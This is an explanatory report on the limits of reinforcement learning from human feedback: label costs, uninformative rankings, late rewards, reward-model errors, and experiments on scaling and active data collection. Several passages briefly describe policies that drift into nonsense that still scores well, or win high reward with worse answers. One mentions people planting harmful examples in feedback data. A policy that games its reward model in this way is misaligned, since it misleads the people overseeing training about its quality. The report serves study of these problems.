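# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback: costly labels, uninformative ratings, late rewards and unreliable reward models

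## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people judge to be good. People compare or rate some of the model's answers. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as a helpful explanation or a funny story.

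Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and named the result InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

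The method works, and its critics mostly accept this. They object that human judgements are expensive, that each one contains little information and no reasons, that the reward arrives only when an answer is finished, and that the reward model makes errors on prompts and answers unlike those people judged.

### One prompt through the pipeline

One of the example prompts that Ouyang and colleagues print is a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. After pretraining, a model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text, so it may respond with a story or with more requests for stories.

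Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning. A contractor writes a good story about the bear, and the developers train the model to imitate it by raising the probability of each token the contractor wrote. InstructGPT's developers did this with about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model follows instructions fairly well, and it later serves as the reference model, a fixed copy that the model must stay close to during further training.

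The fine-tuned model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. Suppose answer A takes the bear to the beach and back, while answer B has livelier prose but leaves the bear at the beach. A labeller reads both and chooses A. In practice, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

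The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. To connect these numbers to people's choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for contests between pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here P is the probability that a person chooses A, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

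Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model's reward for A is 1 higher than for B, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a less probable choice changes the parameters more. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, which they did by making the contractors' own demonstrations score zero on average.

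The formula also implies that the chance of a human mistake falls towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which would lower the 73% above to 71%. The InstructGPT loss does not include this adjustment.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training, now called the policy, receives a prompt that need not have any human label and writes an answer. The reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less so, in small steps. The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts x and over the policy's own answers y, of

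r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y on prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a number the developers choose. On average the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the second term goes by the name of KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used such a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from the language model it started as. Without one, policies often drift into nonsense that happens to score well.

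InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, which makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model weak. If training makes answer A a thousand times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.14, small beside a reward gap of 1. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy that maximises the objective, which is the end point of unlimited training: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). With a gap of 1 and a β of 0.02, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B would still be preferred 27 times in 100, but this policy would almost always choose A. InstructGPT's training run had a fixed length and may not have come anywhere near this limit, but training pushes the policy towards it, which explains why small errors in the reward model can matter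 so much. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it also reduces the improvement where the reward model is right.

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons used answers from the supervised models, and only some used answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

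### Why not ask people directly?

A rating is already a number, so in principle a person could supply the rewards directly during training. Christiano and colleagues rejected this as "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. When they used a learned reward instead, their contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, took three to five seconds over each pair, and spent between half an hour and five hours per task.

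For language models, using a reward model reduces the number of answers people must label by less than this suggests. Ouyang and colleagues trained each policy on 256,000 answers. Their reward model learned from 33,000 prompts with four to nine ranked answers each, or between 132,000 and 297,000 answers that people had read. Labelling one training run by hand would have taken effort of the same order. But the reward model also avoided delays. Training proceeded in batches of 512 answers, so without it contractors would have had to score a fresh batch before each of 500 updates while the hardware sat idle. The reward model could also be reused. A single one served policies of three sizes, in several variants, and could have served any number of further runs.

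Reinforcement learning also needs a numerical reward, so the reward model has to turn a comparison such as "A is better than B" into a score for A alone.

RLHF relies on an assumption, which Chaudhari and colleagues spell out, that as labels accumulate, a model that judges answers should improve faster than a model that writes them, because judging is the simpler problem. If this assumption holds, the reward model can usefully score answers no person has seen. Much of the criticism of RLHF is about how often the assumption fails.

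### RLHF among other kinds of post-training

"Post-training" covers everything developers do to a language model after pretraining. RLHF was its central technique in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with a revision dated November 2026, describes the broader set of techniques that has since developed around it. Lambert classes RLHF as the dominant method of preference fine-tuning. Post-training also includes instruction tuning, which is the supervised imitation of the first step above, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a check such as a unit test or a known correct answer supplies the reward.

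*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how training with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier and keeps the policy optimisation the same. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that this approach suits mathematics and code that are easy to verify, but not tasks that are hard to verify or have no verifiable answer. Writing a story about a bear is one such task, because no unit test can measure how good the story is.

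Current recipes therefore combine verifiable rewards with preference reward models. According to Lambert, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was trained at large scale on verifiable problems, then went through a final stage that used both kinds of reward. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, with reinforcement learning in each specialty, and merging their skills into one model. This account is based on open recipes because the developers of the leading closed models have not published full details. One open recipe, *Rufus-Air* (2026), still ends with an RLHF stage, which aims for concise, helpful and harmless answers and produced the released model. That stage used prompts from a well-known preference dataset but none of its human labels. An existing open reward model supplied every score, so human judgement influenced this stage only indirectly.

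### Two critiques

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is the broader of the two main critiques. Its 32 authors surveyed the literature, without running new experiments, and sorted the problems they found by stage: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, training the policy, and training both together. They also reviewed possible remedies and proposed that companies disclose more about how they use RLHF.

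"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" divides the problems with RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. A problem is tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF. Careless labelling mistakes are tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would help. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. People's inability to evaluate very difficult work is fundamental because taking more care wouldn't enable them to judge it. The paper lists 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones.

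The survey classes three of the four limits in this report as fundamental: the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, the trade-off between its richness and efficiency, and the reward model's errors on unfamiliar inputs. It does not list late rewards separately. The closest entry is the general difficulty of optimising policies, which the survey classes as tractable and where it briefly mentions sparse rewards.

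Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and several cases marginal. They class reward-model errors as fundamental because a finite sample can never perfectly represent an unlimited range of inputs, but this is true of every learned system. They class careless labelling as tractable, while granting that nobody can eliminate it entirely. Since both problems can be meaningfully reduced but not eliminated, neither standard explains why they are classed differently. The label also depends on how RLHF is defined. Casper and colleagues define it as including a reward model, so a method that trains a policy on written comments without one falls outside, even if the change in practice is modest. "Fundamental" here means that a problem will not disappear within RLHF as they define it, whether the problem is large or small.

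Chaudhari and colleagues cover fewer topics but examine the reward model in more depth. Their critique, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in September 2025, combines a literature review with a theoretical argument. They begin the argument with assumptions that strongly favour RLHF. They assume that there is a true reward function, which gives every answer the score people's judgement would give it, and that human feedback reveals this function without error wherever people provide it. They also assume that the reward model fits every labelled example exactly. They then ask what can still go wrong.

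Even under generous assumptions about the labels, the analysis finds that many problems remain. Many different functions fit the labelled examples perfectly but differ everywhere else, and the data don't determine which one is right. The reward still comes only at the end of the answer. A single score per answer also averages over people who disagree, so it may match no actual person's preferences. Cleaner labels alone therefore cannot answer the argument. The analysis shows that a reward model can be wrong outside its data, but finding out how wrong the models in use are requires measurements.

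### What "sparse feedback" means

Critics often complain that human feedback is sparse. Chaudhari and colleagues use the idea of sparsity in three senses, and solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

The first is late reward, which arises during reinforcement learning. The policy may write hundreds of tokens about the bear (InstructGPT allowed up to a thousand) and receive a single score for all of them. If the story fails only in its last sentence, the score does not show where the problem is, and the algorithm must work out over many samples which tokens lowered it. The KL penalty applies at every token, but it measures distance from the reference model, not quality. Learning from comparisons does not by itself require a single score at the end. In the robot and Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people also compared whole clips, but the reward predictor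 scored each moment within them, and the agent received those scores as it acted. Reward models for text usually score complete answers because people judged complete answers.

Labels can also be uninformative because they record only which output the labeller preferred. "A over B" does not show whether the labeller preferred A for its ending, length or tone, or how strongly. Sometimes labellers provide more information, but training does not use it. InstructGPT's labellers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output failed to follow the instruction, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

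Thin coverage arises earlier, when developers decide which prompts and answers people will label, and it causes problems when the reward model has to score others. Chaudhari and colleagues define two ratios to measure coverage: the share of all possible prompts that people have labelled and, for those prompts, the share of all possible answers. Both are tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so 33,000 labelled prompts and 33 million are both a negligible share. But the ratios exaggerate the difficulty, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no policy would write, and they cannot distinguish a good dataset from a poor one. It is more useful to ask how closely the labelled examples resemble the prompts and answers that the reward model will score in training. Developers can improve the resemblance by paying people to label more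 examples or better-chosen ones.

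## What human feedback data costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a single human comparison costs 67 cents. The estimate is for a task in which a labeller reads a Reddit post and two candidate summaries, averaging 304 words in total, and picks the better summary. At the time, Google Cloud's annotation service charged $90 to $129 per thousand units of 50 words, or about 11 cents a unit, and 304 words make just over six units.

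This is a list price for classification work, and Lee and colleagues assumed that a comparison would cost the same. They note that it excludes annotator training and any premium for experts. It also excludes the cost of the prompt, the answers and any second opinion. The price depends on these extras, but even more on how long a judgement takes and who makes it.

### What a usable comparison includes

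Prompts taken from logs of users' requests cost almost nothing, but a good question about tax law takes a tax lawyer time to write. The model then produces two or more answers to the prompt, usually for a few cents at most, and a labeller reads the prompt and all the answers and chooses the best one.

The developer or a data vendor also has to recruit labellers, test them, teach them the instructions and check their work. Lambert describes the instructions as intricate documents that cover priorities and corner cases. Some buyers also pay for the same judgement several times. The cost analysis in *HRLAIF*, a 2024 paper on AI feedback, gives a price of ¥6.3 for a pair that three annotators label, which was about 88 cents at the time, or 29 cents a judgement. Buyers discard some of the labels. Lambert expects this to happen more with the early batches of a contract, while buyer and vendor are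 still settling what they want.

The table below prices 100,000 usable comparisons under two sets of assumptions. The low wage is £9 (about $12) an hour, which *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports for crowd workers on the platform Prolific. The high wage is $95 an hour, the average that Mercor, which hires professionals to train and test AI models, says it pays contractors, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. The low case allows 90 seconds for a text of about 300 words, enough to read it at 240 words a minute and think briefly.

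The low case adds 25% to pay for management. *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) gives a range of 20% to 30% for annotation platforms' fees, and 25% is the midpoint. The high case adds 50%, because Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and the remaining third equals half their pay. The two-thirds figure comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The other entries are illustrative guesses.

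| Cost per comparison | Low: short summaries, crowd labeller at $12 an hour | High: specialist questions, expert at $95 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Existing collection: $0 | 10 minutes to write: $15.83 |
| Two answers from the model | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| First judgement | 1.5 minutes: $0.30 | 10 minutes: $15.83 |
| Repeat judgements | One more on every tenth pair: $0.03 | Two more on every pair: $31.67 |
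| Screening and training | 250 paid hours in all: $0.03 | 6,000 paid hours in all: $5.70 |
| Management and vendor's margin | 25% on top of pay: $0.09 | 50% on top of pay: $34.52 |
| Replacing discarded labels | 10% discarded: $0.05 | 20% discarded: $25.91 |
| **One usable comparison** | **$0.51** | **$129.56** |
| **100,000 usable comparisons** | **$51,000** | **$13 million** |

The high total is about 250 times the low one, mostly because of differences in labour time and wages. Writing and judging take 40 minutes of labour per comparison in the high case and less than two in the low case, and an hour of labour costs eight times as much in the high case. Repeat judgements also add to the high price, which would fall to about $70 if a single expert judged each pair.

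Simpler judgements cost less than either case. In the 2026 study, labels on 5,000 TikTok comments for a hate speech detection project cost $416. That is 8.3 cents a label, or about 25 seconds of work at the same wage. Short comments are much quicker to judge than pairs of answers, so this price is close to the minimum for any human label and too low to use as an estimate for comparisons.

### How many comparisons developers have bought

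The rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 labelled prompts contain between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. A labeller who ranks nine answers reads nine texts and produces 36 pairs, whereas 36 separate comparisons would require reading 72 texts. But pairs from one ranking overlap and carry less information than the same number of independent pairs, so ranking reduces the work by less than these counts suggest.

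Other datasets from those years are similar in size. OpenAI's collection of judgements on Reddit summaries has 92,000 comparisons, which would cost about $62,000 to label again at 67 cents each. Anthropic's two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness have more than 40,000 training examples each. Meta used more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023, and Sarr prices those comparisons at between $300,000 and $670,000.

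A company would probably pay more than Sarr's range. Sarr multiplies the number of pairs by 30 or 67 cents and leaves out management, quality control and delays, which Sarr thinks can double or triple the direct expense. Lambert treats $500,000 as a smaller contract with a data vendor. That sum would buy nearly a million comparisons at the low price in the table, but fewer than 4,000 at the high price.

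The sizes of human preference datasets are harder to find for recent models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert names HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, both from the chip maker NVIDIA, as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. The mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, so it would be hard for outsiders to tell if developers were using few human comparisons, or fewer than before. Spending figures are little help, because the vendors that sell these comparisons also sell many other kinds of data.

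### When the labeller has to be an expert

Crowd workers can judge which summary of a Reddit post reads better, but they can't reliably judge which of two answers about a drug interaction is right. By 2024 companies were already hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data (Fortune, 2024). William Falcon, who ran the AI development platform Lightning AI, told Fortune that legal advice required such experts but a chat with a virtual friend did not.

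Expert labelling is now a large business. Mercor says it has more than 30,000 experts, and it pays for work well beyond medicine and law. Fast Company Middle East found it advertising for "recreation workers" at $60 to $80 an hour. Contractors receive about two-thirds of what customers pay, so an expert who earns $95 an hour costs the customer about $140.

Sarr puts the price of a comparison at $5 to $50 for an expert and more than $100 for a rare specialist, but doesn't name a source. The range is at least plausible, since at $95 an hour, $5 pays for three minutes of an expert's time and $50 for about half an hour, before any margin. Experts also do work other than comparisons. Mercor's experts write rubrics, lists of criteria that engineers use to grade many answers, so an hour of expert time can help grade more answers than a price per comparison suggests.

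Finding experts also costs money. Mercor uses an AI system to interview candidates by video for 20 minutes each, according to Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors. By February 2025 Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants. If each sat one interview, that would be 156,000 hours of applicants' time, though little of it would have required a human interviewer. Fast Company Middle East reports that AI companies often order training data from several vendors and compare the results, so they pay more than once to find out whose labels are good.

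### What laboratories spend

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the estimated 2024 revenue of data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported cost of the computing used to train six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Total labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the total computing cost.

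The comparison favours a high ratio of labelling to computing costs. For computing, Zhu and Kang count only the final training run of each model, leaving out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. For labelling, they count the vendors' whole revenue, including money from customers whose models, such as Google's Gemini, aren't among the six. The labelling total also covers more than RLHF, because it includes every kind of data these firms sell for post-training, such as written demonstrations and problems with checkable answers, as well as comparisons.

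Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the figure largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The figure probably doesn't measure growth in total spending. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so an 88-fold rise would put the labelling companies' combined 2023 revenue at only perhaps $10 million or $20 million.

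Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on an assumed price. In one, the Chinese developer MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples, and the computing cost about $500,000. Zhu and Kang assume that a person labelled each sample for $100, so the data would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. They point out that even at $10 a sample, the data would cost nearly three times as much as the computing. But they don't know that people labelled the samples. If another model or an existing collection supplied many of the answers, the data could have cost far less.

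Newer figures show that the market has grown. 茄子 reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from foundation model developers. Its competitor Handshake has reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

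Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (2025) found no good statistics for the industry as a whole, but investors and insiders gave rough estimates that laboratories spent over $10 billion on data in 2025. Nearly all of it came from about five companies, which would average around $2 billion each. That total is surprisingly high compared with suppliers' known revenues. Scale AI was expecting $2 billion that year and Mercor took in less than $614 million, so other suppliers would have had to receive most of the money.

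AI developers' spending figures put an upper limit on what they could have paid for human data. Using press reports of Anthropic's projections, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that the company spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on everything else, including salaries. Even if all of that last sum had gone on human data, the data would have cost only 0.7 times as much as the research computing. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI could also separate out staff costs. The remaining spending, which covered marketing, offices and other expenses as well as data, was 0.6 times the cost of research computing at MiniMax and about a quarter of it at Z.ai.

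OpenAI also expects to spend far less on training data than on training models. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million for a year's training data. The Decoder reports that the company plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, which is 64 times as much. The two forecasts may come from different dates, and the data budget may include licences for published text, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

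Zhu and Kang may well be right that human data costs more than a final training run. Human data may still not be a leading company's largest research expense, because final runs are only part of the computing that research uses. A university group that can rent enough hardware for a few hundred dollars may be unable to pay for 100,000 comparisons, even at 51 cents each.

### Cost against quality

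Casper and colleagues argue that more money doesn't remove the problem, because a developer with any finite budget has to choose between more labels and better ones. Their main example is long conversations. At the price per word that Lee and colleagues used, a comparison that requires reading 3,000 words costs about $6.60. For $67,000, a developer could then buy 100,000 judgements on short summaries or about 10,000 on long conversations. If three people judged each conversation, the same money would cover about 3,400 conversations. Casper and colleagues therefore expect RLHF to work less well on long conversations, whether the developer chooses more labels or better ones.

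Paying labellers by the item encourages them to rush. At 30 cents per comparison, a labeller who spends 90 seconds on each makes $12 an hour, while one who skims and takes 45 seconds makes $24. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but the buyer then pays for slow work too and still has to check for careless work. Some workers now hand their tasks to chatbots, which Casper and colleagues note defeats the purpose of human oversight.

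Giving evaluators more time may not help enough when the questions are hard. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people evaluating summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Experts might catch more of them, but they cost more to hire.

Screening labellers is a cheaper way to get consistent labels, but it affects whose judgement the model learns. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. About half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Developers can also collect free judgements from their products' users, but these may be biased, and someone may deliberately plant harmful examples. Or developers can buy fewer labels and choose them better, for instance by asking people about the pairs where the reward model's predictions are least certain. Casper and colleagues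 consider this helpful but warn that neural networks' estimates of their own certainty can be unreliable.

Chaudhari and colleagues argue that an accurate reward model needs an impractical amount of feedback, because people cannot cover enough of the space of possible inputs. Cheaper labels would not by themselves resolve that problem. Whether a developer can afford enough labels depends on how much each further batch improves the model.

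### Cheap next to demonstrations, but quicker to age

The usual argument for collecting comparisons is that they cost less than demonstrations. Lambert and Casper et al. both observe that judging an answer is generally easier than writing a good one. If a contractor earning $12 an hour needs half an hour to write a 300-word story about a bear, the demonstration costs $6, which would also pay for 20 judgements of 90 seconds each. The advantage shrinks when checking an answer takes almost as long as producing it, as it can with a difficult proof or a legal opinion.

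Labels can also be reused, so the cost per project of a public dataset falls as more projects train on it. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained their reward models on comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had already collected, without paying for new ones.

Reuse has a limit, however, because comparisons help most when they are on-policy, meaning that people judged answers from the current model or a similar one. A new model makes different mistakes, which old labels don't cover. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 stages partly for this reason. Alex Ratner, whose company Snorkel AI sells data-labelling tools, told Fortune that business data also needs relabelling over time to stay current.

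Because labels need to be fresh, poor timing can also waste money. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Buyers have to book work in demanding fields, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. If a team's training system isn't ready when the labels arrive, the team can't easily postpone delivery, and the data may go stale before anyone uses it. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a final model.

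Demonstrations don't become outdated this way. Developers train a base model on them directly, so it doesn't matter which version of the policy was current when the contractor wrote them. A developer can reuse a $6 story to train the next model, but may have to buy the 30-cent comparison again.

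## How much additional labels improve a model

The price of comparisons would hardly matter if RLHF needed only a few thousand. Developers have bought far more, but RLHF may not need that many. They usually collect comparisons in bulk, on random pairs of answers from a model that isn't updated during collection, and this may waste most of the labels.

Researchers measure the benefit of more labels by reward-model accuracy or policy quality. Reward-model accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the judge chose. Policy quality is how good the trained model's answers are, measured on benchmarks or as a win rate against another model. A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, and many studies measure only one.

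### Small returns from larger datasets

Reward-model accuracy rises slowly as labels accumulate. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected judgements on Reddit summaries for OpenAI, estimated that each doubling of the dataset, up to about 65,000 comparisons, added 1.1% to accuracy. At that rate, ten times as many labels add less than four percentage points. Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of four public datasets, which contain 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each. Each doubling helped most on the safety dataset SafeRLHF, adding 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling on all four datasets.

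These figures are for new comparisons from the same dataset. On RewardBench, a broader test that includes chat, reasoning and safety, more data often didn't improve the score and sometimes lowered it. A sample of 10,000 comparisons, or 10% of a dataset, was often enough. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the subject of the comparisons can matter more than their number.

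Shen, Sharma and Qin did not train any policies, and accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is for training one. They describe their reward models as robust because the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy when 30% of the labels were reversed. But random guessing is right half the time, so it would keep 71% of a peak accuracy of 70%. The predicted probabilities also moved towards 50% as more labels were reversed. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap between two answers' scores as well as which score is higher, but accuracy measures only which is higher.

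Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. Scores on most reasoning benchmarks rose quickly at first and then barely improved, while the reward kept rising. Sampling more answers to each prompt also soon made little difference. The average over five benchmarks was 50.7 before reinforcement learning, 52.3 with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a larger reward model, the last two figures were 53.5 and 53.6. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model, with the average gain on reasoning tasks falling from 4.4% for a policy of 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one of 200 billion.

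Hou and colleagues found that their reward model became steadily better at picking correct solutions to new problems as they increased its training set from an eighth of 11,000 mathematics questions to all of them, with 40 solutions to each question. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions to existing questions. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how much additional human comparisons would help.

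At ByteDance, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million prompts to their original 1 million, but performance didn't improve. Their *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this to the reward model, which scored the policy's answer above a strong reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference. They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and started training with mathematics and code. With both changes, human evaluators' overall score for their larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts lowered performance.

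Neither team collected more human comparisons for these policy runs, so the results show only that training longer against the same reward model soon stops helping. New comparisons might still have helped.

### Collecting comparisons while the model learns

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested four ways of gathering comparisons at Google DeepMind. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning, and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Each prompt received one comparison, and the prompts came in batches of 64. They measured success by the policy's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 other prompts. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback made the choices in place of people.

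Offline RLHF runs the usual pipeline once and collects all of the simulated rater's choices before training starts. Every comparison is therefore between two answers from the starting model, however much the policy changes later.

Periodic RLHF repeats this process. After every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, the team fitted a new reward model to all the data so far and trained a new policy, which generated the answers for the next round. Meta used a similar approach for Llama 2, in 14 stages. Shorter rounds work better, but each one requires training both models from scratch.

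Online RLHF avoids this by adjusting both models slightly after every batch. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them, picked at random. The reward model learns from those choices. The policy then learns from the compared pair and from the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16. It also learns from another 64 prompts without labels, using the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring answers to each.

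For each pair of answers, the policy update uses the predicted probability that one beats the other, minus one half. If that probability is 70%, the better answer gets a signal of +0.2, which makes it more probable, and the worse one gets −0.2. With these signals alone, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and the team could also go back to an earlier version of the policy, but both gave worse results than adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.05, for example, the two signals would become +0.25 and −0.15. This may help because making a poor answer less probable makes other text more probable, and that text may be no better. The nudge shifts the balance towards answers the policy already produces.

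Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with a better way of choosing which pair of answers to compare. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each network starts from different random values, so their predictions tend to differ where the data don't yet show which answer is better. For each of the 120 possible pairs of 16 answers, every network predicts the chance that one answer beats the other. The rater then compares the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

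The variance is 0.16 if half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, and zero if they all predict 50%. The method therefore skips pairs that the reward model confidently scores as ties, even though the rater's choice is impossible to predict. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

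With this method, fewer than 20,000 comparisons gave the same win rate as 200,000 with offline RLHF. At the prices estimated earlier, the 180,000 comparisons saved would cost between $92,000 and $23 million. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF, so a developer that already collects comparisons in stages would save less.

The method also brings back some of the waiting that reward models were supposed to avoid. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 312 rounds, and each round has to finish before the next can start. With 64 labellers working at once, that would take about eight hours at 90 seconds per comparison, or 52 hours at ten minutes. This is feasible but would be hard to combine with a contract under which a vendor delivers labels once a week.

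### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would achieve with a million comparisons what offline RLHF would achieve with a billion. They extrapolated this thousandfold gain from 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection assumes five times as many comparisons as they had for their method and 5,000 times as many for offline RLHF.

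They fitted the win rate w after n comparisons with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n / a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. Under this formula, each doubling of n cuts the share of losses by the same proportion, and b determines how large the cut is. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. A small error in either estimate would change the projected gain a lot.

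The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between new and old answers would have to grow without limit for that to happen. If the average gap could never exceed 4 points, the win rate could not rise above about 98%. If offline RLHF levelled off first, no number of comparisons would let it catch up, and the true gain would be larger than projected. If information-directed exploration levelled off first, the gain would be smaller. The tenfold gain deserves much more confidence than the thousandfold one because only the tenfold gain was measured.

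### Would it work with real raters?

The simulated rater's choices are partly random, but they follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes. Human raters get tired, skim, and disagree with one another. Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator's preferences may be as complex as real ones because the simulator is so much larger than the policy. That is reasonable, but simulated and human raters differ in more than complexity.

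*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studies control tasks, not language models, and its main experiments use artificial labels from a single consistent rater. The algorithms had difficulty in an additional test with real crowd-sourced labels, and the paper suggests that differences between raters were a likely cause.

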